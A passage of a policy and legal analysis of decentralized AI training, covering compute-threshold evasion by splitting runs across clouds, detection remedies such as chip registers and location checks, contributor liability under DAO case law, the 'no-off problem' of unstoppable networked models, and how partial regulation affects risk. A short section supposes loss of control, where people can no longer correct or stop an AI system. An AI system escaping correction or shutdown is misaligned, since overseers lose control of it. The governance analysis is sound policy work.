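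The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimate in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own enough chips to matter, even if each could combine all its sites. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so an official who doubted a developer's figure could compare it with those records.

Officials don't yet make that comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check reported totals or to confirm that developers had disclosed every run.

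### What changes when training spreads out

Kryś and colleagues describe two obstacles to detecting dispersed training. Several small sites are harder to notice than one that uses as much power as a town. A developer could also divide a run among cloud companies so that each handles too little to report, which they call "compute structuring". Training methods that need little communication make compute structuring more feasible, but Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

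Neither problem is serious when a company trains across its own data centers. Google is just as easy to identify with four sites as with one, and a government can still follow its chip purchases. Google's 2026 test weakened Transformer's other argument, that linking hidden sites would take fiber-optic construction too big to miss, because it linked four regions at speeds that existing connections can handle.

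An open network, by contrast, is visible because it has to recruit. Covenant AI and Pluralis told the public what they were training and invited people to join. A regulator could have followed both runs from the start, but it would have struggled to give orders to contributors in many countries.

Dispersed training is hardest to regulate when the developer wants to hide it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that regulators need rules designed to detect and prevent such runs, which a compute threshold alone can't do.

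### What could detect a dispersed run

| Remedy | What it could detect | Cost in privacy and administration | In use in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting compute per model | Nothing by itself, but it brings split runs under the law | Low | Yes, in the EU and three states |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Big renters, and split runs if clouds pool their records | High | Only in parts of export law |
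| Register of chips | Large undeclared stocks | Low for data centers, high for home computers | No |
| Chips that report location | Smuggled chips | Moderate | No, but a bill is before Congress |
| Limits on memory | Sites able to train a large model | Moderate | Only as an export control |
| Whistleblower rewards | Secret projects with staff | Low | Apparently not for AI training |
| Inspections | Hidden chips and false records | High per visit | For exported chips, not for training runs |

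The EU AI Act counts computing per model. It adds up all the computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so a developer that uses ten sites still has one total. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also required owners to report any individual cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A test like that can miss several smaller sites working on one model, and fast links have become a less reliable sign of serious training.

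The American export rule of November 2026 shows how to count capacity across sites. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center they know provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, those 760 would take five months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

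The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. This definition seems to fit a cloud company with several sites, but it's less clear whether it fits machines with different owners that exchange an update every 20 minutes. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

Counting computing power per model reveals very little about anyone's private activity, but developers need to agree on what to count. Covenant-72B's total would be roughly 40% higher if it included work that participants submitted but the system discarded.

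Chips that counted their own operations would make it harder for developers to file false reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but the company built them for debugging, not for catching owners who cheat. Regulators will probably have to depend on developers' own figures into the 2030s.

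Rules could require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents a lot of computing power, as banks must do with their customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a strict version. Providers would log all use under verified identities, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the records. In a milder version, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and flag anyone approaching a threshold, without looking at data or code.

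A single cloud provider can't detect a training run that is split among several. Suppose three providers each find that a customer has used 40% of a reporting threshold. None of them has to report it, but a regulator that receives all three figures can add them up to 120%. This works only if the records show who ultimately owns the customer, since the three accounts could be in the names of different companies. Kryś and colleagues think that detection will be difficult without such sharing and that work on customer checks is going too slowly.

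Software can help by identifying which customers are training models. In tests on cooperative users, programs detected AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested them on users who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a training run is spread across providers.

Privacy is a considerable problem, because cloud companies also serve hospitals, law firms and newspapers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that customer checks conflict with privacy rules. It also expresses doubt that monitoring customers' activity on the scale required would be legally or commercially viable. Limiting the checks to the few customers who rent thousands of chips would avoid much of the problem.

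The Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have finalized them. Export law now includes parts of that proposal. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China if the buyer screens its own remote users, and the November rule gives data centers a reason to find out where a customer's parent company is based. Neither rule gives officials a list of who is training large models, and cloud checks can't cover people who contribute their own machines.

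A central register could list each advanced chip by number and record every owner from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. This would help find someone who had quietly collected thousands of chips, but it wouldn't show how the chips were being used.

The small number of factories makes a register practical, at least for data center chips. Extending it to home computers would be much more intrusive. Some of the cards that trained Pluralis-8B had no more memory than cards sold for gaming, so a register that covered every possible contributor would include many people who only play games. No country appears to have a general register, though customs records can already help trace suspicious shipments.

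A server at a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal, to which the chip replies with proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds in total, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. Light covers about 1,500 kilometers in that time, so the chip must be within that distance of the server.

Chip location verification would mostly help against smuggling. It wouldn't flag a split training run if every chip is where its owner said it would be. The privacy risk is fairly low because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data on it.

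Cost estimates for verifying chip locations vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It calls for physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results, which a software-only budget wouldn't cover. It says the system will probably produce useful leads, but that its weaknesses have received too little attention.

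The Chip Security Act would require safeguards against the diversion of exported chips. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, and by mid-November negotiators were discussing it as part of the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location signals are only one of several permitted methods and that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not affect a training run on chips that never left the United States.

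The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

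Nvidia has also campaigned against "kill switches". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require them. Foster wants to go further next year and require a license to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. That could give the government real control over a dispersed run, but it would also give whoever issued the licenses power over every lawful user of those chips.

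Most dispersed training needs a whole copy of the model at each site, so a rule could cover any site with enough fast memory to train a large model, even if its chips were too slow or too few to meet a computing-power threshold. Rahman recommends thresholds for both memory and computing power. Kryś and colleagues suggest giving more weight in export controls to how quickly chips can access their memory. Fast memory can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, so it's difficult to economize on.

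A memory test would work better for Covenant-72B than for Pluralis-8B, whose training split the model among small machines. It would also cover some scientific computing unrelated to language models. American export rules already control fast memory, but no domestic reporting rule appears to use memory as a criterion.

Limits on the links between chips look less promising. The Commerce Department once asked for comments on a design that would cap communication outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte per second. Nobody makes such chips, and training methods in which chips communicate rarely would reduce the benefit.

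A secret training run needs engineers, suppliers and funding, so insiders or payment records could expose it. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers, but the frontier AI laws don't appear to offer rewards. Under American securities law, informants receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects in large cases. The same share of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not be enough to persuade an engineer to risk a career. Reward programs cost little to run and don't require surveillance, but officials would have to sort out mistaken and malicious reports.

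Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, which means searching financial records for signs of a hidden project. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $83 million in rented chips, which is hard to hide from banks and auditors. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $8 million, which would be much easier to overlook in a big company's accounts.

Officials can inspect a data center, count its chips and compare them with the records. This requires no new technology, but each visit takes skilled staff and may expose trade secrets. Rehman objects to the Chip Security Act's mention of "periodic" audits because an owner who expects a visit can move equipment out beforehand. Unannounced visits would be better.

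Inspectors also need to know where to go. Electricity records and heat detected from the air can help them find a large undeclared site, although no published study has measured how often power use would lead them to the wrong place. These signs are of little use for finding machines scattered among homes. Inspecting those machines would mean entering thousands of private houses, usually with a warrant, to look for hardware that is legal to own.

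### Are thresholds still worth having?

Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers startups. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare startups, they miss smaller models that have become as capable as the old large ones. For example, he wrote that 18 months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important tests. Ball later argued for regulating companies by their spending.

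Ball sees dispersed training as a further problem for rules based on computing power. If cloud companies must check only customers above a published limit, people can avoid the checks by staying below it. Ball also worries more generally that attempts to control AI could drive development out of sight, though he accepts thresholds as a temporary way to identify a few leading companies. In 2024 he didn't know whether training could be split among data centers with different owners. Covenant-72B has since shown that it can, at least at a modest scale.

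*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the legal research institute LawAI, defends such thresholds as a first filter. It acknowledges that training compute is an imprecise measure of danger, especially for specialized biology models, which can be risky even when small. But capability tests come later, cost more and have no standard method, so LawAI would use a threshold to decide which models to test.

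LawAI also wants regulators to be able to change the threshold and to leave a margin below it. It says improvements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A regulator worried about what a 10^26 FLOP model can do might therefore start testing between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. LawAI suggests that open models may need a lower threshold than closed ones.

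Ball's point about more efficient training is stronger than the point about splitting a run. If the law counts compute per model, splitting a run may hide a violation but doesn't make it legal, whereas a more efficient method brings the model below the threshold. Ball's preferred test, which is based on company spending, would also fail to cover a network of volunteers that trained a frontier model, because the network has no research budget of $1 billion.

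Heim and Pilz think fears about dispersed training are overstated, mainly because so few companies own enough chips. Their view has held up for frontier models. Transformer's article adds that reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out, could change this by moving training to smaller, less visible places. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far behind and defenses improve in the meantime.

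How long governments have to prepare is uncertain. If decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year, as they did on average from 2020 to 2025, the largest would reach 10^25 FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B. At the slower pace between Consilience and Covenant-72B, it would take more than six years. Pooling cloud records and registering new data center chips would help against hidden runs of every kind. Both would take years to set up, so it makes sense to start before an open network gets near the threshold.

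## Who is liable when anonymous contributors train a model together?

Whoever organized the training run is the easiest party to hold liable. The main pooled runs so far have all had an organizer that supplied the software and decided what to train. Contributors are harder to hold liable, although American courts have allowed lawsuits against members of online organizations that supposedly had no owner. If a run had no organizer, a court might still hold someone liable, but that person might be unable to pay the damages or stop the model.

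### Who did what in Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a good test case because anyone with the right hardware could join without giving a name.

| Party | In this run | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator and coordinator | Covenant AI | Design, data, schedule and publication | Almost everything, except who some contributors were |
| Authors of the protocol | Covenant AI staff, academics and a co-founder of Bittensor | Rules for scoring and combining work | How the software worked |
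| Compute contributors | At least 70 accounts | Their own machines | The public plan and the current weights |
| Validator | A program that scored submissions | Which updates went into the model | Each account's record |
| Token holders | Owners of Bittensor's currency | Some influence over which projects get paid | Public information |
| Host | Hugging Face | The download page | What the uploader disclosed |
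| Deployers | Anyone who runs the model | Its instructions, tools and users | How people use it |

Besides starting the run, Covenant AI's team (Lidin and colleagues) chose the training text, prepared it and assigned portions to contributors. When progress stalled late in the run, the team cut the size of the shared updates by about a third. It also fine-tuned the finished model separately from the network.

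Contributors had far less power. They ran the prescribed program on the text assigned to them and could leave at any time, but they couldn't choose what the model learned. The system scaled each update so that no single participant could dominate the result.

Contributors were also only partly anonymous. The blockchain recorded only account numbers, which can change hands, so there may have been more than 70 participants. But each participant had to store its updates with Cloudflare, an American company, and many presumably rented chips from a cloud provider. An investigator with a court order could ask those companies for names and payment records.

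It can also be unclear who controls the underlying network. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant AI's projects and taken away its power to moderate its own channels. Steeves did not address the accusations in his first public posts. If the accusations are true, a court could treat Steeves as one of the people running the network, whatever its official structure.

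### Who counts as the developer

In Europe, the duties fall on a model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider in a joint project is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself, depending on the facts and contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

Covenant AI is therefore the most obvious provider of Covenant-72B. Its duties are light because the model's permissive license should qualify it for the open-source waiver. The contributors would have no provider duties.

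The rule works less well without a coordinator. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which a court could read broadly enough to cover an unincorporated network. But the Commission would still need someone to contact and someone with money to pay a fine. The guidelines' reference to contracts doesn't help much either if the participants have agreed only to run the same software.

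California's SB 53 covers a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, which includes an organizer that owns no chips. That person must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. An organizer would presumably meet this test if other people's machines did the work at its direction, though it could argue that the contributors "used" the computing. A contributor that supplied 1% of such a run would have used only about 10^24 FLOP, so it probably wouldn't be a frontier developer. Covenant-72B's training used about 200 times less computing than the threshold, so that run wouldn't have made anyone a frontier developer.

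The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, has the clearest definition of a developer, which is someone who sets the training objectives and also performs or directs the training, fine-tuning or release. Covenant AI meets both conditions. A contributor performs some of the training but doesn't set the objectives, so would not be a developer. Token holders might together count as one if they voted on what to train and then directed the work through further votes.

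Ball's draft would demand little of such a developer, since a network is unlikely to spend the $1 billion over three years that would bring it under the draft's safety framework. In a lawsuit over harm, the court would also consider who had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and legal authority to direct the AI system in the situation that caused the harm. Once the weights are public, that is usually whoever is running the model. The draft creates no presumption either way, so an organizer could still be liable for carelessness before release.

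### When members count as partners

The closest court cases about contributors involve decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote on decisions with digital tokens, often without setting up a company. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Each partner can then be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

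In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued a DAO that ran a trading platform. The platform's founders had handed control to the DAO, partly hoping to put the platform out of regulators' reach. The agency served the lawsuit through the site's help chat and a post in its online forum. The DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, stop trading and take down its website. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that the court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association under California law. Because this was a default judgment, the DAO's members never tested that theory at trial.

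*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* concerned the same platform under its earlier name. Thieves stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency after a developer fell for a phishing email. Users who lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego let them proceed against people and investment firms that allegedly held the DAO's voting tokens. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, those defendants could be general partners, which would make each of them liable for the whole loss.

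Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* points out that the ruling means only that the partnership theory is plausible enough to deserve a hearing. At that stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the court hadn't found that the token holders were partners.

Lido is a much larger DAO that pools people's cryptocurrency, earns rewards on it and keeps a share. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin argued that Lido was just software and couldn't be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, noting that Lido allegedly held votes, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees.

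The judge also let Samuels proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido or planned to. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about its role. As in *Sarcuni*, the ruling only allowed the remaining claims to go forward.

The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes Miles Jennings, a lawyer for Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, objecting that under the ruling even posting in a forum could make someone liable. The ruling didn't go that far. Samuels argued that the partners were those able to take a meaningful part in running the business, and the dismissal of Robot Ventures shows that buying tokens wasn't enough on its own. But Chhabria left open the possibility that evidence would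 show a wider partnership, perhaps including everyone who had voted or held a token.

Covenant-72B's contributors look less like partners than Lido's big investors do. The contributors earned tokens for supplying computing power, much as contractors earn fees, and the finished model is free, so they have no obvious business to own together. Someone who held a large stake in the network and helped decide what to train would be more exposed to liability.

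The risk would be greater under a plan from Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes giving contributors partial ownership of a model in proportion to the computing they supply, with tradable rights to use it. Long argues that volunteers alone will never supply enough chips for a frontier model. But people who jointly own a model and earn money from it come close to California's definition of a partnership, so offering ownership to attract enough chips could also make every contributor liable for the others' mistakes.

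### Code without an operator

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law applies to property, and the court reasoned that nobody could own programs that nobody could change or stop others from using. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

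Published weights resemble the immutable smart contracts in *Van Loon* because no one can change or withdraw the copies already in circulation. But a training run needs chips, which somebody owns. So *Van Loon* might help people who want to keep using a finished model, but it offers less protection to a network that is still training one. The decision also interprets only one sanctions statute, and Congress could write a different rule for AI.

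Prosecutors separately charged Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash. They argued that Storm and the other founders ran the website through which most people used it, and made money from it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction, and prosecutors could seek a second trial on the other charges.

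Together, the two cases suggest that a developer who runs a business around code is helped very little by the code having no operator. Covenant AI recruited participants and published the model under its own name, so it could hardly claim that it only wrote software.

### Encouraging other people's misuse

An organizer might also be liable for what users do with the model if it encouraged them to do it. The leading American case is *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Two companies distributed software that let people swap files directly between their computers. The companies didn't store the files, and the software had lawful uses. But they had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost a copyright case, and they earned more from advertising as piracy grew. The Supreme Court held unanimously that someone who distributes a product to promote copyright infringement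 is liable for the infringement that follows. Grokster settled for $50 million and shut down, and the other company, StreamCast, later lost in the lower court.

*Grokster* is still good law. If courts applied it to AI, an organizer that advertised its model as a tool for breaking into computers would be most at risk. Covenant AI would be at less risk because it presented its model as a general-purpose research achievement. A contributor that only supplied chips would be safer still. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because they knew terrorists were among their users.

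*Grokster* concerns copyright, and other courts might not extend it to hacking or biological weapons. It also depends on intent, so it doesn't cover an organizer that is merely careless. That gap matters for safety rules because the organizer of a dangerous model is more likely to have skipped a test than to have intended harm.

### Dividing a $50 million loss

Suppose a criminal uses a pooled model to shut down a hospital's computers and causes $50 million of harm. The run had 100 contributors, each supplying 1% of the computing, and investigators can identify 20 of them. Suppose too that a court holds all 100 liable. (This would be hard to achieve in practice. The hospital would have to show that the contributors were negligent or were partners of someone who was, and the defense would blame the criminal.)

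Under proportionate liability, each contributor owes 1% of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares.

| | Proportionate | Joint and several |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one identified contributor can owe | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Most the hospital can recover | $10 million | $50 million |
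| Recovery if all 20 can pay $1 million each | $10 million | $20 million |
| Recovery if one of the 20 is a rich company | $10 million | $50 million |

Whether the contributors are partners could therefore make a $40 million difference to the hospital, because partners are jointly and severally liable. Outside partnerships, American states differ on which losses carry joint and several liability.

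Both rules give contributors a reason to stay anonymous. Being identified costs a contributor $500,000 under the proportionate rule, and $2.5 million under the joint rule if the 20 identified contributors split the bill evenly. The joint rule costs them more because their right to recover money from the other 80 is worthless if nobody can find them.

If contributors thought there was a 1% chance of such a disaster, they would each expect to lose $5,000 under the proportionate rule and $25,000 under the joint rule. Renting eight chips for the whole Covenant-72B run, about 80 days, would have cost roughly $97,000, so even the joint rule might not deter an ordinary contributor. A rich company that expected to pay the whole bill would face an expected loss of $500,000, about five times the rent, and would probably stay away. That could leave the network with contributors who are poor or hard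 to find.

One good effect of joint liability is that it would give the 20 identified contributors a strong reason to join only runs that check identities, since each one's bill would fall from $2.5 million to $500,000 if all 100 had to give their names. Whether this outweighs the incentive to hide depends on how easy hiding is. Identity checks seem realistic for networks that need $50-an-hour machines, but they would be much harder for a network of home graphics cards.

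A major problem with holding contributors liable is that they can't do much to prevent the harm. They don't choose the data, and they can't easily test a half-finished model for dangerous abilities. Making them pay may compensate a victim such as a hospital, but it puts most of the pressure on people who didn't decide how the model was trained.

Someone may also have changed the model before the attack. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* argues that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. When more than one manufacturer is liable for the same damage, it makes them jointly and severally liable, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial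 activity. It compensates only individuals, so injured patients could claim under it but the hospital couldn't.

Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can test whether a harmful output came from the original or from later changes. Covenant AI has published intermediate and final versions of its model, which makes this test possible. The test could separate Covenant AI's responsibility from a later modifier's, but it couldn't trace an ordinary harmful answer to one of the 70 contributors, because training blended all their work.

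### Making somebody responsible

A law could require every pooled training run above a certain size to have a registered sponsor, a company or other legal person that takes on all the duties of a developer. This would be a small burden for today's projects, which already have organizers. Contributors could easily follow the law by checking a public register before joining a large run, since contributing to an unregistered one would be illegal. But a sponsor could be a shell company with no assets, so registration doesn't guarantee that anyone can pay.

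A compulsory bond or insurance policy would solve that problem for losses up to the insured amount. American nuclear law similarly requires $500 million of private liability insurance for each large reactor. But renting the machines whose work went into Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $1.6 million, and a $50 million bond is about 30 times that. Insurance would be cheaper, but at a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, the fair premium would still be $500,000, or nearly a third of the rent, before the insurer's costs and profit. Insurers also have no history of such losses to base a price on. It would make more sense to exempt models as weak as Covenant-72B and require cover only above a compute threshold or after a worrying test result.

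Making the coordinator liable puts the cost on the party best able to choose safer data and test the model. But a startup with $5 million has no more to lose from a $50 million disaster than from a $5 million one. And if liability depends on control, coordinators have a reason to give control away, and those with the most to hide would do so first. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by attaching duties to whoever starts a training run, as SB 53 does, even if that person later hands it over.

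Hosts could also have a duty to check the register. In the Covenant-72B run, that duty would have applied to Cloudflare during training and Hugging Face afterwards. Both are established companies that would probably comply. A network could still avoid the check by moving to its own storage and spreading the weights by direct file sharing, but it would lose speed, convenience and many of its users.

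The best combination is probably a registered sponsor with insurance that grows with the size of the training run, backed by a duty on hosts to turn away large unregistered projects. This would leave small volunteer projects alone, and courts wouldn't have to decide whether 100 strangers formed a partnership.

### The no-off problem

Money doesn't help when a model is doing damage and nobody can stop it. Long calls this inability to stop a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk that Protocol Learning adds. A company can cut the power to a data center, but a model on a decentralized network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, participants would have to withdraw together and quickly, even though they might be earning money from the model, and newcomers would have to turn down the same income.

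Covenant-72B could have been stopped during training. Covenant AI could have stopped publishing data, someone could have switched off the validator, or Cloudflare could have closed the accounts that held the updates. After publication, the model could not be recalled, like any other open-weight model.

A network that splits the model among its members is different, because no one machine has the whole thing. Suppose a model has 50 parts and ten machines hold each part. The model stops working if all ten holders of any one part leave. If 90% of the machines obey a shutdown order at the same moment, and which ones obey is random, the chance that at least one part disappears is

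1 − (1 − 0.9^10)^50 ≈ 100%.

If only half obey, the chance is about 5%, so a government would need a large majority to cooperate, though not everyone. They would also have to act at once, because the remaining machines could otherwise copy the scarce parts to new members, and anyone who had saved a backup could bring the model back.

A court order may not stop the model. American courts generally don't hold people in contempt for failing to do something impossible, though many reject that defense from people who made compliance impossible themselves. An individual contributor could obey by unplugging one machine, which would change nothing. An organizer that deliberately built a network without an off switch would have a weaker defense, but punishing the organizer wouldn't stop the model either.

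Long suggests that a government could stop a training run in an emergency by joining repeatedly and submitting bad updates until the model was ruined. This would work best if the network checked only some of the work and punished cheats by confiscating their deposits, because the government could afford to keep losing deposits. If the network could check all work efficiently and accurately, the attack would fail, and Long thinks that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

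Despite this, Long argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall danger from frontier AI. The training data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden flaws. Many owners would share decisions that a few companies now make alone, and pooling their computing would give them less reason to race each other. Most importantly, the weights would be "unextractable", meaning nobody could assemble a usable copy for less than the cost of training the model again. A criminal couldn't download the model and strip out its safeguards, as they could with open weights, and any change would need the network's approval.

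The argument about unextractable weights is the strongest, at least compared with open-weight release. If the technology worked, a harmful model would exist in one network instead of on thousands of private computers, and the owners could vote to fix it. But the technology would also have to prevent the organizer from extracting the weights, and Pluralis kept complete copies of its own 2026 model. Public training data helps, but no one can tell from it in advance what a model will be able to do.

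Shared governance is a weaker safeguard because the people voting on a shutdown would profit from the model, and those who supplied the most computing would have the most influence. A law could require large networks to give an outside body a shutdown key before training starts. The network would no longer be fully decentralized, and a thief or a hostile government might get the key. Contributors who joined to escape central control would probably object, but without the key, a shutdown order would work only if the contributors agreed to it.

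## Does one developer outside the regime defeat its purpose?

One developer outside the regime usually doesn't defeat its purpose. If each developer adds a separate chance of disaster, covering most of them removes most of the danger. That gain is lost only if nearly all of the removed danger moves to the outsider. But one outsider can defeat the purpose of the rules if a single published model is enough to cause the harm. Partial coverage also works badly if all developers share the same hidden flaw, or if the rules slow careful developers so much that a careless one takes the lead.

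### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's efforts to protect or provide something for everyone combine in different ways. Sometimes only the total counts, as when factories cut air pollution. Sometimes the smallest effort decides the result. If each family on an island looks after one stretch of the dike, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. And sometimes only the largest effort matters, as in the search for a vaccine. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the weakest-link rule as

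X = min x_i,

where x_i is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets. For the best-shot rule, the minimum becomes a maximum.

Suppose that five developers each take 2 units of care, and a law raises four of them to 8. (The units are invented.)

| How care combines | No law | Four covered | All five covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 34 | 40 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Best shot | 2 | 8 | 8 |

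Covering four of the five developers achieves 80% of the possible improvement under the sum rule, none of it under the weakest-link rule, and all of it under the best-shot rule.

The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later applied these ideas to problems between countries. Sandler described "weaker-link" cases, in which extra effort by some countries makes up for part of another's neglect. Barrett used smallpox to show that one problem can combine several of these types. One good vaccine was enough for the whole world, but eradication required every country to stop the disease from spreading.

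In weakest-link problems, people have less reason to leave the work to others when they know that their own failure will make everyone fail. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in experiments, where free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. This incentive weakens when nobody knows how much effort is enough. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) found that this uncertainty was particularly damaging in weakest-link experiments, although non-binding pledges helped. AI developers face the same uncertainty, because nobody knows how much care would make an advanced model safe.

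### Which type is AI risk?

**Misuse** of published weights comes closest to a weakest-link problem, because criminals anywhere can use a single public model that helps people make pathogens. But a careless developer doesn't add to this danger if its models are too weak to help with a pathogen. Hacking is more of a weaker-link problem, because defenders can make up for some carelessness. When a company fixes a software flaw, everyone who installs the fix is protected against every model that could have exploited it. Defenses against a new pathogen take much longer to build.

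**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that this danger depends on the most capable AI system. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, and the danger grows as the gap widens. Under this assumption, a developer outside the regime adds no danger while it trails the covered developers, so a regime that covered only the leaders would be enough for as long as they led.

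That seems too optimistic if a model somewhat behind the frontier could also escape control. In that case, each developer with a capable enough model adds its own chance of disaster, and the total risk is roughly the sum of those chances. Research on control differs because one lab could discover a reliable method and publish it, as with the smallpox vaccine, but every lab would still have to use it.

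Competitive pressure comes mostly from close rivals, so an outsider can matter without building a dangerous model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants reacted to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If this carries over to companies, an outsider that matches Google is a bigger problem than five small ones far behind. The outsider may also be most reckless while it is trying to catch up.

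Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this pressure could matter when three labs race for a commercial prize. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. These figures depend on assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partially, which achieves much less than a common rule.

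An outsider that published everything could reduce this pressure. In the same model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because none of them can get ahead. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this, since they come late and labs keep some research private.

### A worked example with five developers

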